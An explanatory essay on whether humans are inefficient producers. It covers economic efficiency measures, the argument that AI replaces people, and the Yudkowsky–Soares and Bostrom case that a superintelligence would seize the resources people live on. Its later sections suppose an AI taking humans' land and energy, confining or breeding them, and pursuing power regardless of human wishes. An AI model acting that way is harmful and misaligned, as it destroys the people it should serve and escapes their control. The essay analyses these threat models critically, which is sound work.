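# Why the claim that humans are inefficient producers depends on the goal

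## What efficiency measures and how the argument about humans uses it

Efficiency is the amount of a wanted result that a producer gets for each unit of some resource it uses. Engineers use it to rank lamps and engines, economists use it to rank firms and hospitals, and people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) use it to rank machines against humans. Some of these writers argue that AI systems will replace people because the systems produce text, pictures, computer code or advice more efficiently. Modest versions of this argument concern one job at a time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have put forward the most sweeping version, that a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would find humans an inefficient means to almost any goal.

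Nobody can rank producers, though, without saying what they are supposed to produce and whether it matters who produces it. People usually skip both questions because the answers seem obvious. When they are, the prediction is well founded. In other cases it depends on a goal that nobody stated and that the people concerned may not have.

### Useful output over cost

In its simplest form efficiency is a fraction:

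efficiency = useful result ÷ cost

When output and input are measured in the same unit, such as joules, efficiency is a percentage. Otherwise it keeps its units, as in miles per gallon or patients per nurse-hour. Measuring efficiency requires choosing which input to count, such as money, hours or electricity. Someone also has to decide which outputs are useful, since most processes produce several things at once, and this choice is easier to miss.

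The public health paper *The fallacy of the equity-efficiency trade off* (Reidpath, Olafsdottir and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea of efficiency back to heat engines. An engine turns only some of its heat into motion, and only some of that motion does work that anyone wants. The paper says that which outputs people seek is "entirely a matter of judgement". It adds that a factory's workers and managers may disagree about what the factory is for. If so, they will also disagree about how efficient it is, even if they accept all the same measurements.

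The efficiency of an incandescent light bulb depends on its use. It glows because current heats a filament, and it turns less than 5 per cent of the electricity into visible light. Nearly all the rest becomes heat, much of it infrared radiation. The best LED lamps turn more than half of their power into light, so the old bulb is a very inefficient lamp, which is why many governments have banned it for general lighting. But if a farmer hangs the same bulb in a cold shed to warm newly hatched chicks, the heat is the useful output and the light is a by-product.

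Even "a good heater" is too vague to settle which device is best, because slight changes in what the farmer wants change the ranking. If the goal is to warm a closed room, the bulb and the LED lamp are equally efficient, since the walls absorb their light and practically 100 per cent of the electricity ends up as heat. A heat pump, which moves warmth in from outdoors, provides several times as much heat for the same electricity. The bulb does well if the goal is to radiate warmth onto whatever sits beneath it.

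### Several inputs and several outputs

Unlike a bulb, a firm has many inputs that matter, and economists have two standard ways of handling this. Tjalling Koopmans defined technical efficiency in 1951 without using prices. A producer is technically efficient if it cannot increase any output without cutting another output or using more of some input, and cannot reduce any input without using more of another or giving up some output. This definition separates efficient producers from inefficient ones but doesn't measure how inefficient they are. Michael Farrell supplied a measure in 1957, in work that *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement* (Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell, 2004) calls his most lasting achievement. Farrell asked by what proportion a producer could shrink all its inputs together and still produce the same output.

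Suppose a translation office uses 10 hours of labour and 10 hours of computing to translate a manual. A rival produces an equally good translation with 8 hours of each. The first office could therefore cut both inputs to 80 per cent of their present level, so its technical efficiency is 80 per cent. A third office does the same job with 5 hours of labour and 14 of computing. Technical efficiency can't rank the third office against the second, because the third uses less labour but more computing.

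Which office is cheapest depends on input prices. With labour at $20 an hour and computing at $5, the first office spends $250, the second $200 and the third $170. The first office's cost efficiency is the lowest cost divided by its own, 170/250, or 68 per cent. In Farrell's approach, that figure is the product of technical efficiency (80 per cent) and allocative efficiency (170/200, or 85 per cent), which measures how well the office chose its mix of inputs. Aparicio (2013) found that these two factors can differ significantly with the method of calculation.

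If the price of labour falls to $5 an hour, the second office spends $80 and the third $95, so their order reverses even though nobody works any faster. Similarly, a claim that AI does some job at lower cost than people depends partly on wages and the price of computing at a given time, as well as on what people and machines can do.

Scale can also reverse an efficiency ranking. Reidpath and colleagues draw two crossing curves, each showing how much output a policy yields at each level of input. One policy is more efficient below the crossing point, and the other is more efficient above it. For example, a person may well be more efficient at translating a single letter, and a specially built system more efficient at translating a million. Reidpath and colleagues point out that the curves can be compared only if both policies use the same measure of input and the same measure of output.

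### When one producer wins whatever the goal

The replacement argument is strongest in an exception to this dependence on goals, which economists call dominance. One producer dominates another if it yields at least as much of every output that anyone values, uses no more of any input, and is strictly better on at least one output or input. It then does at least as well however one weights the outputs and inputs, and strictly better if all of them carry some weight, so someone who has established dominance does not need to know the goal in any detail.

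Consider three imaginary bakeries with the same daily costs.

| Bakery | Loaves | Cakes | Score if a loaf counts double | Score if a cake counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60 | 20 | 140 | 100 |
| South | 30 | 50 | 110 | 130 |
| East | 25 | 45 | 95 | 115 |

South dominates East because it bakes five more loaves and five more cakes, so no weighting can put East ahead. Neither North nor South dominates the other, so their ranking depends on the weights. North ranks above South if a loaf is worth more than a cake, and below it if a loaf is worth less.

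East is inefficient, because South makes more of both products with the same resources. North is efficient in Koopmans's sense, at least among these three. Yet once a cake is worth more than 1.4 loaves, East's output is worth more than North's. The textbook chapter *Efficiency Measures* makes the general point that an inefficient firm may be better than a fully efficient one. It compares this to running, where a moderate speed in the right direction can be better than full speed off course.

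The economists Hoberg and Baumgärtner (2014), in *Value pluralism, trade-offs and efficiencies*, apply the same test to values such as equality or freedom. They call a state of affairs value-efficient if nobody could realise one value more fully without realising another less. They regard this criterion as uncontroversial because it requires no weighing of one value against another. Without weights, however, the criterion leaves many options unranked. They prove that in any value-efficient state at least two of the values are in conflict.

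Another of their results bears directly on claims about replacement. When there are three or more values, a rise in two of them doesn't show that the starting point was inefficient, because the third may have fallen. Suppose a clinic replaces its receptionists with software and gets both faster bookings and fewer errors. Whether the software dominates depends on whether speed and accuracy were everything the patients valued about the front desk. If some of them also valued a conversation with a person, the comparison omits an output on which the software scores nothing.

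So a dominance claim about AI has to cover everything people value in the work, including any value they place on a human having done it. The evidence usually supports only the much weaker claim that AI does the measured task better and more cheaply.

### Whether efficiency can be an aim of its own

People sometimes speak as if efficiency were itself the goal, and as if slow, expensive humans would have no place in an efficient world. Welfare economists have long argued about a similar way of talking. They often describe a trade-off between equity, meaning a fair distribution, and efficiency, as though a society could give up some of one to get more of the other. Julian Le Grand (1990) argued in *Equity versus efficiency* that this trade-off makes no sense.

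Jiménez Buedo (2005), in *The Trade-off between efficiency and equality*, reconstructs Le Grand's reasoning. Two things can trade off against each other only if both are objectives in the same sense. Le Grand defines an allocation of resources as efficient when society cannot move towards one of its objectives without moving away from another. Efficiency is therefore defined in terms of society's objectives and cannot itself be one of them, though equity probably is. Efficiency is a secondary aim, which has content only once somebody has named the primary ones.

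Le Grand then considers two things people might still mean when they talk about the trade-off. One is economic growth. But growth is worth having only if it satisfies somebody's wants, and discussions of it tend to leave out its drawbacks, such as longer working hours. The other is Pareto optimality, the condition in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Le Grand treats this as a judgement about what makes a society good that already includes a view about fairness, so a conflict between equity and Pareto optimality is at least partly a conflict between two notions of equity. The political theorist Steven Lukes, whom Jiménez Buedo quotes, concluded that the trade-off is either incoherent or a coded way of referring to other trade-offs.

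Jiménez Buedo thinks this makes it too easy to avoid the question of whether redistribution reduces growth. That is a factual question about what an economy can produce, and it can't be settled by judging what growth is worth. She cites American experiments of the 1970s with a negative income tax, a scheme of payments to poor families. The government had to spend almost two dollars to raise family incomes by one, which is a real loss whatever it is called. Hoberg and Baumgärtner also allow for trade-offs between a means and an end, provided that the speaker specifies which ends the means is supposed to serve.

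Both replies seem right, and neither treats efficiency as a goal in itself. The loss in the experiments is a loss of money, which is a specific outcome. Le Grand himself went back to calling efficiency a goal. *Equity versus efficiency* (Sassi, Le Grand and Archard, 2001), an article about Britain's National Health Service, discusses policies that may set "the goals of equity and efficiency" against each other. This shorthand is common in health policy. *Making the trade-off between efficiency and equity*, a book chapter, explicitly defines efficiency as "maximising some index of health". The conflict is then between more health in total and a fairer distribution of health, which is a sensible thing to argue about. Reidpath and colleagues object to the shorthand because it implicitly treats total health as the real goal and makes fairness look like an embarrassment. Lefeber and Vietorisz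 (2016) say more bluntly of economic policy in general that "efficiency for its own sake cannot be a policy goal."

A technical definition of efficiency can also assume a goal without stating it. Van Staveren (2007) observes in *The ethics of efficiency* that Pareto efficiency tracks the satisfaction of desires and ignores how much of a resource is used up. She mentions landowners who keep land for status and grow nothing on it. If the state gave the land to landless farmers, they would grow food on it, but the owners would be worse off, so leaving the land idle is Pareto efficient. Measured by crops per hectare, the same arrangement is wasteful. When someone says only that humans are inefficient, it is fair to ask what they are counting.

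### The replacement argument and its missing premise

With these definitions in place, the argument about humans fits into three lines.

1. AI makes X at lower cost than humans do.
2. Whoever directs production uses the most efficient means to what they want.
3. So AI replaces humans in making X.

Both premises are plausible for many values of X, but they use "efficient" in different senses. Line 1 is the claim that AI is more efficient at producing X. Line 2 is about efficiency in achieving whatever the director wants. The director may be a customer, a firm, a government or, in the more speculative versions, an AI. If the director wants something other than X, or wants X and something else, the most efficient way to produce X may not be the most efficient way to achieve the director's goal. The conclusion therefore rests on an equivocation and does not follow from the premises.

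Suppose a grandmother wants a drawing from her grandson to put on the fridge. An image generator makes better drawings in seconds, for a few cents. Line 1 is true of drawings, and Line 2 is true of the grandmother, who doesn't want to waste anyone's time. She still doesn't replace the boy, because she wants a drawing by him, which the generator cannot produce.

The argument is valid only with the added premise that the director wants nothing but X, as a fungible output. Outputs are fungible when they serve the goal equally well whoever or whatever made them. Banknotes are the standard case, since any ten-pound note pays a ten-pound debt. A hotel's clean sheets are nearly fungible, because few guests care who or what ironed them. A goal is output-only if any result with the right properties meets it, whatever the result's origin. The grandmother's goal is person-involving, meaning that its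 description requires a human to have taken part, made the thing or supplied the information.

The "cost" in line 1 has to include whatever else the AI system could have produced in the same time. If computing capacity is scarce, a system that is better than people at everything may still be worth more on some tasks than on others, and its owner may leave the others to people. This qualification weakens as capacity grows. It is separate from the missing premise because it applies even to output-only goals.

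Defenders of the argument can point out that this premise is often true. Nobody minds who calculated the load on a bridge as long as the figure is right, and much paid work produces results of this kind. The example of the grandmother's fridge shows that the argument is invalid as stated, but not that it fails for accountancy.

Goals also change with prices. In *PPBS*, an essay on government budgeting, the political scientist Wildavsky (1967) distinguished "pure efficiency", in which a technician meets a fixed objective at the lowest cost, from "mixed efficiency", in which an analyst alters the objective to suit the available resources. A school that wanted human tutors for every pupil might see the price of software and decide that its goal was good exam results. The missing premise, false when the school set its original goal, would then have become true by the time it signed the contract.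 The school would have changed its goal, even though the decision looks on paper like an efficient choice of means. Pupils or parents who never agreed to the change could reasonably say they had lost something.

A third defence is that people misdescribe their own wants. A patient who asks for a human doctor may really want patience and a correct diagnosis, which until recently only humans offered. If a machine offered both, the preference for a human might or might not fade. Because reflection alone can't settle this, one has to look at what people choose when two products differ only in provenance, the true history of who made a thing and how.

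Firms complicate the picture, because a firm that cares only about profit has an output-only goal. Its customers' goals reach it through the prices they will pay. Say a human-made product sells at price p(H) and costs c(H), while the AI-made version sells at p(A) and costs c(A). Per item sold, the firm earns more by employing people when

p(H) − p(A) > c(H) − c(A).

If a portrait by a human painter costs $200 more to make than a generated one, the painter is the more profitable choice only if buyers will pay over $200 extra for the human-made one. So a preference for a person's involvement can be sincere and widespread but still too weak to keep anyone in work. It may have no effect on what buyers pay if they cannot tell which version they are getting. Market value also leaves out other things people care about. Goodwin, in *Is efficiency always the goal?*, notes that policies aimed at getting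 the most health or fairness from given resources may differ greatly from policies that maximise the market value of production.

Person-involving goals come in three kinds. Some require participation; a village football match, for example, needs villagers on the pitch. Others require authenticity, meaning that a thing must come from a particular source, such as a letter from a friend. The third kind requires human-generated data; a study of what the people of a town eat, for example, needs information from them.

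A goal that requires a person's involvement counts against the argument only if somebody actually has it. Otherwise, one could exempt any job from the argument by adding "by a human" to its description. A robot would fail by definition if the hotel wanted sheets ironed by a human, but the hotel does not want that. The best evidence that somebody has such a goal is what they pay or give up when a cheaper product with the same visible qualities is available.

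## The claim that a superintelligence would find humans inefficient for almost any goal

No superintelligence exists to observe, so claims about what one would do with humans have to rest on reasoning about its goals. A goal here is the outcome that a system selects its actions to bring about, whether or not it has feelings about that outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known claim of this kind in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, they say their two central points are that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about humans even slightly.

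### The symmetry example

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to people who hope that an AI with some attractive interest would keep humanity around to serve it. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber believed that an AI with a preference for making things simple would end up loving humans, because humans are good simplifiers. Elon Musk's company xAI plans to make its AI care about truth and curiosity, since humans generate truths and inspire curiosity. Words like "truth" sound so pleasant that readers may stop checking the reasoning, so Yudkowsky and Soares work through a duller example, a preference for symmetry.

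An optimist could argue that an AI with symmetry as its goal would value humans, because the left and right sides of their bodies match and they make many symmetrical objects, such as car wheels. The reply to this argument has three steps.

1. Humans are not the best source of symmetry. The AI could rearrange the atoms of a human body into something more symmetrical, or turn a city into factories that make symmetrical objects more efficiently. Yudkowsky and Soares see the same mistake in the film *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in pods to generate heat and electricity, although better generators exist.
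2. The people now alive are not the best humans for the purpose. Suppose the AI has an odd notion of symmetry on which human bodies score very highly. It would then get more of what it wants by cloning the most symmetrical person alive, or by engineering new people.
3. Freedom and good health are not the cheapest way to keep them. People who wander about use space and energy that could support more symmetrical bodies, so the AI would store them compactly, much as egg farmers store hens.

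All three steps apply the same test. Suppose the AI wants as much of some quantity M as it can get. It will leave the present population free and well only if no other use of the same matter, energy and space yields more M. The AI could replace humans with machines, breed different humans or confine the ones it has, so leaving people as they are must yield at least as much M as each of these alternatives. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore accuse the optimist of relying on a series of coincidences.

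This version of the replacement argument avoids the equivocation in the three-line version. Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers to choose a "concrete metric" for the AI first and then ask whether humans maximise it, so X and the director's goal are the same thing. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't have to show that machines dominate humans on every output anybody values, because only the AI's metric counts.

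How far the argument gets depends on the metric, as four invented goals illustrate.

| What the AI wants as much of as possible | Does it need humans? | Does it need the people now alive? | Does it need them healthy and free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical objects | No | No | No |
| Drawings by human hands | Yes | No | No |
| Long lives for the people now alive | Yes | Yes | Healthy only |
| Good and free lives for the people now alive | Yes | Yes | Yes |

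An AI that wanted drawings by human hands would have a person-involving goal, and step 1 would fail because no machine could replace the humans. But the AI could still breed people who draw quickly and keep them in cells. The same is true of an AI that kept humans as a source of data. Being irreplaceable would therefore give people only limited protection. Of these four goals, only the last blocks all three steps.

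### Different goals that call for the same resources

A superintelligence that found humans inefficient might still leave them alone, as people leave a pebble on a mountainside that serves hardly any human purpose. Humans would be at risk only if the AI also had a use for what they occupy and consume, or saw them as a threat.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general reason to expect this. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might want only to calculate the digits of pi. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, improve the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom argues that an agent with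 mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, and he notes that human beings are themselves physical resources.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a more formal test. A class of strategies X is a convergent instrumental strategy if the best strategy for most compactly describable goals falls inside X. The entry's example involves four superintelligences: one maximises paperclips, one maximises diamonds, one wants a single button to stay pressed for as long as possible, and one works for a flourishing civilisation of happy beings. All four would want to transport matter and energy efficiently. Convergence therefore implies that AIs with very different goals would want much the same things. It does not by itself imply that an AI would harm anyone, since the AI devoted to happy beings is among the four.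 What happens to people depends on whether the AI's goal gives them any weight.

Modest goals don't obviously avoid the problem. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, an AI that cared only about digital things would still need matter and energy to make more of them. Bostrom imagines an AI whose entire goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use further resources to count them repeatedly, because each check makes success a little more certain. It has a reason to stop only if checking uses up something that matters to the goal, or if some other action serves the goal better.

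Bostrom limits his thesis in several ways. An agent that cannot easily gather and convert resources may find that acquiring more is not worth the effort. An agent facing rivals of similar power has strategic reasons to behave differently, and Bostrom says that people do not yet fully understand those reasons. The thesis also does not predict which actions an agent would take to pursue its aims.

Later writers disagree about how much of the thesis is right. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks it may have limited use for prediction. Without substantive information about an agent's final goals, one can't always say which of its options gives it more power. Whether a chip factory or a seaport would give an AI more power, for instance, might depend on what the AI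 wanted. Tarsney finds the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and Yudkowsky and Soares have such agents in mind. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more sceptical. It examines the leading defences of the thesis, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, and argues that none supports a version strong enough to show that power-seeking AI threatens human existence.

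The claim that an AI would find energy useful is much weaker than the claim that it would take the energy people live on. Almost any company could use more money, but few rob banks, because they would probably get caught and most of the people who run them wouldn't want to do it. A superintelligence that nobody could resist wouldn't be deterred by the risk of getting caught, so its restraint would depend only on what it cares about.

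"Almost any goal" is also ambiguous. It can mean most of the goals that an AI could have, or most of the goals that an AI is likely to have. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes argue by counting possibilities. On another page of the supplement, *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they write that there are far more scenarios in which an AI does something else than scenarios in which it builds a flourishing human civilisation. That is surely true, but a count gives a probability only if the selection among the possibilities is more or less random. Nearly every possible sequence of a hundred letters is gibberish, yet most of what people type makes sense because they are trying to make sense. AI developers also have aims, and many of them want an AI that treats people well.

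Yudkowsky and Soares have a better answer to this than counting goals. They say that developers grow AIs through training rather than crafting them, and that observers can infer little from an AI's good behaviour in training about what it will do once it is smarter and has many more options. If they are right, developers' good intentions may not help much. *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a blog post about their book, accepts a significant chance of extinction but rejects near-certainty, partly because people might design a superintelligence to be humble and cautious. Bostrom takes a position in between. He thinks deliberate effort might produce an AI that values human welfare, but that an AI that values only the digits of pi is probably easier to build.

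So the efficiency argument leaves much of the risk undetermined. Someone who thinks training has a 60 per cent chance of producing an AI that cares about people in the right way can accept every step of the symmetry argument and still put the chance of a good outcome at around 60 per cent. To conclude that extinction is nearly certain, Yudkowsky and Soares also need their other central claim, that such care is very unlikely.

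### An AI that cares a little

They allow that an AI could care about people, and write that it has to care at least a little to keep them alive and well. A little could be enough, because Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. An AI that collected all the rest could leave Earth its sunlight and give up very little energy.

In the *Transcript* of a Q&A for the podcast *Bankless*, Yudkowsky agrees that a tiny degree of care would spare humanity, but says producing it is basically the same problem as producing complete care. He compares it to a computer that usually runs DOS, a 1980s operating system, but runs Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require somebody to write all of Windows 11.

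Yudkowsky and Soares develop this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, where they imagine an AI with millions or billions of preferences. One is for "free people getting what they want", and the AI spends a billionth of the universe's resources on it. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. It might count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber all other animals. Its other preferences might lead it to alter the humans it preserved, just as people who love nature might still rid it of some parasites. Yudkowsky and Soares say these are illustrations, not predictions.

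The comparison with Windows shows that giving a goal a small weight makes it no easier to specify. It is weaker evidence that the goal is hard to instil. Programmers write an operating system line by line, but nobody writes an AI's preferences that way, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves stress. Some form of care might therefore emerge in training without anybody having specified it in full. They expect that it would take the wrong form. Their list shows how many wrong forms there are, but again not how likely each one is.

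They also concede that developers would not have to list every human value. An AI could in principle have the single aim of doing what people mean and work out the details from there. They think humanity might one day learn how to give an AI that aim, but not with today's training methods and not while companies are racing each other.

### Whose goal directs production

In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that if a superintelligence were building a power plant or designing an experiment, humans would only slow it down. In chess, a human and an AI together play worse than the AI alone. They say that doctors who combine their own knowledge with an AI's often diagnose patients less well than the AI does by itself. They also argue that a superintelligence wouldn't need to keep humans for the diversity of their advice, because it could design AI minds that were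 more diverse than people and used much less energy.

These are all output-only goals, but the same fields also have person-involving goals. A chess fan may want to watch two people compete, and a patient may want to hear bad news from a doctor who has sat with other patients in the same position. A town council that consults residents about a bus route wants a diverse list of suggestions, but it also wants to give those residents a say. Examples that leave out such goals can't establish a claim about almost any preference.

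But the examples of the fan, the patient and the council do not refute Yudkowsky and Soares either, since they only show what some humans want, and the claim is about what the AI wants. An AI has reason to give the chess fan her match only if it cares about her or needs something from her. Phrases such as "the objective" and "the problem" make it easy to confuse what humans want with what the AI wants, because they leave out whose objective or problem it is.

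Suppose a barber's customers will pay him $30 because they like having a person cut their hair, though a robot would do it equally well for $10. If a company owns the robots and wants the customers' money, their preference determines what gets produced, and the barber has work as long as they can afford him. If the customers have lost their own jobs to AI, they may like him just as much but still go to the robot or cut their hair at home. If an AI controls the electricity, buildings and land for its own purposes, the customers' preferences have no effect on what anyone produces unless they own something the AI wants and cannot simply take.

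*AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the optimistic case for a world where humans are still in charge. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The essay predicts that humans will own the AIs and spend the gains on goods and services that humans can produce. It also argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so they can specialise and trade with them. It doesn't claim that higher wages are guaranteed everywhere and always.

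This forecast is compatible with what Yudkowsky and Soares say about an AI that nobody controls. The disagreement is over whether people would stay in control of systems far more capable than themselves. Ownership also matters, because if a few hundred people owned nearly all the AIs, production would mostly follow their tastes.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of upkeep

An AI that did not care about people might still profit from trading with them. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two producers can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, a principle economists call comparative advantage. In the usual version of his example, England needs 100 hours of work to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs 90 and 80. Each country wants one unit of each. Without trade, England works 220 hours and Portugal 170. If England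 makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two of wine, and they swap one unit for one, England works 200 hours and Portugal 160. Portugal gains even though it is quicker at both tasks, because its advantage is greater in wine than in cloth.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this result compares trading with being left alone. Portugal trades because it does better that way than by making both its own cloth and its own wine. If an English dictator conquered Portugal, he would still have reason to divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on his preferences. The post adds that a conqueror sometimes takes both the labour and the land. European colonists in North America, for example, traded furs with indigenous nations and also took their territory.

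An example, measured in units of whatever the AI wants, shows why the option of being left alone matters so much. The AI could inspect pipes itself, but that would tie up machines that could produce 2 units a day elsewhere, so a woman who inspects them is worth 2 units a day to it. She will do the job for 1 unit a day. If she exists anyway, on land the AI can't touch, the AI gains 1 unit a day by hiring her, and she gains too.

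But she needs food, warmth and space. Suppose that the land and energy that make up her upkeep would yield the AI 50 units a day if it used them for its own machines. Her work is worth 2 at most, so even if she worked for nothing, the AI would do better to take what she lives on. It does better to leave her in place only if

v − w + c > u − f

where v is the value of her work to the AI, w is her wage, c is the value the AI places on her life for its own sake, u is what her upkeep would yield the AI, and f is the cost of taking it. With v = 2, w = 1 and u = 50, c and f together have to exceed 49. The result in four situations, in units a day, is as follows.

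| Situation | AI's gain if it leaves her and trades | AI's gain if it takes her upkeep | Better for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot take her upkeep | 1 | Not possible | Trade |
| Taking it costs nothing | 1 | 50 | Take |
| Taking it costs 60 | 1 | −10 | Trade |
| Taking it costs nothing, but the AI values her life at 55 | 56 | 50 | Trade |

The table omits a worse possibility, that the AI imprisons her and makes her work, which corresponds to step 3 of the symmetry argument. Suppose a cell and basic rations used only 1 of the 50 units. The AI could then use the other 49 itself and still make her inspect pipes, for a total of 51. This is more than the 50 it would get without her, so her usefulness gives the AI a reason to keep her alive without giving it any reason to leave her free.

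Another LessWrong post, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, concludes that an AI will trade with people whose protection is already guaranteed, and that trade gives no extra security to people without such guarantees. Weak protection may not be enough. If a failed attempt to take the woman's upkeep cost the AI only that day's trade, the AI would gain on average by trying whenever its chance of success was above 2 per cent, since 2 per cent of 50 is 1. Protection can also lapse. Bostrom allows that people might make promoting human welfare an AI's best route to its goal, but he warns that the AI would destroy them as soon as it expected that to serve its goal better.

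The result depends heavily on the figure of 50, which is an assumption. The figure would be low if the AI had plenty of energy and little use for more, and high if energy limited everything the AI did. The economist Noah Smith has argued that comparative advantage could keep people in work even alongside very capable AI. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* reports that he accepts this might not hold if humans and AIs competed for a scarce resource such as energy.

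The figure of 2 may be too generous. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* asked what price would persuade a cook to let a toddler make dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. Human help might likewise have negative value to an AI after accounting for supervision, delays and mistakes. Even when a person's work is worth more than her upkeep, most of the gain may go to the AI or its owner, because comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides divide the benefits, as Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes.

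### Trading with ants

Katja Grace argues in *We don't trade with ants* (2023) that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing away other insects or carrying glue into small cracks. She is replying to people who doubt that an AI would trade with humans, who often say that humans don't trade with ants. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and Grace raises the payment to $5 to tempt the ants away from foraging. She estimates that a colony could move 70 grams of material a day, based on how fast meat ants strip a carcass, and guesses that less than 50 grams of crumbs fall on the floor of a small cafeteria. Ants could therefore sweep it for about $5 a day, while light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour in the United States.

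Grace says nobody hires ants because people can't tell them what they want done or what they would pay. An AI could tell people both. She also thinks the comparison with ants encourages a mistaken picture of trade, in which the two sides swap things of fixed value and the stronger side may as well steal. A person who attacks an ant colony gets some dirt and a few mouthfuls of food, but not the cleaning the ants could have done.

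This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that power alone makes trade pointless. It is less reassuring about land and energy, which the stronger side can take. A builder who wants the ground for foundations will destroy the ant colony under it, even if the ants could have kept the finished kitchen clean for years. Grace answers some of these cases by arguing that even a creature with no skills can be worth paying to move out of the way, if that costs less than killing it. People whose town stood where an AI wanted a solar farm might get such an offer. But they would have nowhere to go if the AI had a use for all the land and sunlight.

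Grace concedes that AI systems will probably at some point do everything humans do, and that humans will then be less useful to AI than ants could be to humans if the two could talk. She adds that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so humans might keep various niche uses for a while. During that period, an AI would still have something to gain by bargaining with people, who could ask for lasting protection as part of the deal.

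## Energy per answer: comparing a person with a language model

A person's upkeep also comes into comparisons with existing AI systems. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, made such a comparison in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. He was speaking at an interview event that The Indian Express held alongside the India AI Impact Summit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*.

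Altman first dismissed claims that ChatGPT uses gallons of water per query. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he then called it "fair" to ask about electricity and said the world should move quickly to nuclear, wind or solar power. He objected only to comparing the energy needed to train a model with the energy a human needs to answer one question, which he called unfair because "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". A person needs 20 years of life and food to get smart, he said, on top of the evolution of the 100 billion people who came before. He said the fair comparison is how much energy a trained model and a human each use to answer a question, and that by this measure AI has "probably" caught up. Complex's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Defends AI's Energy Costs* notes that he cited no source.

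Many people found this callous. The Poke's *Uber tech bro Sam Altman said humans consumed so much more energy* (2026) collected their posts, including one by Patrick S. Tomlinson, who wrote that living and experiencing the world is the entire point of existence. TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient* complained that Altman made people sound as if they exist only to do office work, and that he counted the energy a person uses over a whole life but left out the energy used to train the model. Planet Earth and Beyond's *Sam Altman Is Dangerously Brain-Dead* objected that people and models don't do equivalent work, citing a test in which the best models of the time completed only 2.5 per cent of a set of freelance jobs.

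The complaint about training seems unfair to Altman. He mentioned the 20 years in reply to people who count training only for the model, and his own comparison apparently leaves training out for both the person and the model. He also didn't say that AI should replace anyone. But he never said which part of a person's energy use he was counting, and his conclusion depends almost entirely on that.

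### Ten minutes of a person's time

Suppose a woman takes ten minutes to answer a question and eats 2,400 kilocalories a day. Her food provides about 2.8 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, an average of 116 watts, which is roughly the power of two old 60-watt light bulbs. Over 20 years, it adds up to about 20,000 kWh, or 20 megawatt-hours (MWh).

One could count only the energy used by her brain, which runs on about 20 watts and so uses 3.3 watt-hours (Wh) in ten minutes. *More than MACs* (2025) counts this way for conversation, estimates about 6 joules per spoken word, and finds that language models use less. It includes the brain's whole energy budget, even the part used for sight and hearing, because those processes aren't optional. By the same logic, one should also count the rest of her body, since a brain can't work without one, and this raises the total to 19 Wh.

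To include her upbringing, we spread the 20 MWh over her later work. If she works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, she has time for 480,000 ten-minute answers. Her upbringing then adds 42 Wh to each answer, for a total of about 62 Wh.

But she would be alive and eating whether or not anybody asked her anything, so one could argue that only the extra energy counts. If we assume that concentrating raises her brain's power use by 5 per cent, or 1 watt, her answer uses 0.17 Wh.

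*TokWatt* (2026), a database of energy estimates, gives a reference value of 0.34 Wh for a short chatbot answer, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99 Wh. Altman published the same figure for a ChatGPT query in June 2025. A longer answer takes 2.3 Wh, and a reasoning answer, for which the model works through intermediate steps, takes 4.7 Wh.

| Energy charged to the person | Ten minutes | Against a short chatbot answer (0.34 Wh) | Against a longer answer (2.3 Wh) | Against a reasoning answer (4.7 Wh) |
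|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra energy for thinking | 0.17 Wh | Person uses less | Person uses less | Person uses less |
| Brain | 3.3 Wh | Model uses less | Model uses less | Person uses less |
| Whole body | 19 Wh | Model uses less | Model uses less | Model uses less |
| Whole body and upbringing | 62 Wh | Model uses less | Model uses less | Model uses less |

Altman is right about ordinary chatbot answers if we count all the energy a person's brain or body uses while answering, but wrong if we count only the extra energy the person uses to answer. The last column is less certain because estimates for reasoning answers range from 1.1 to 34 Wh.

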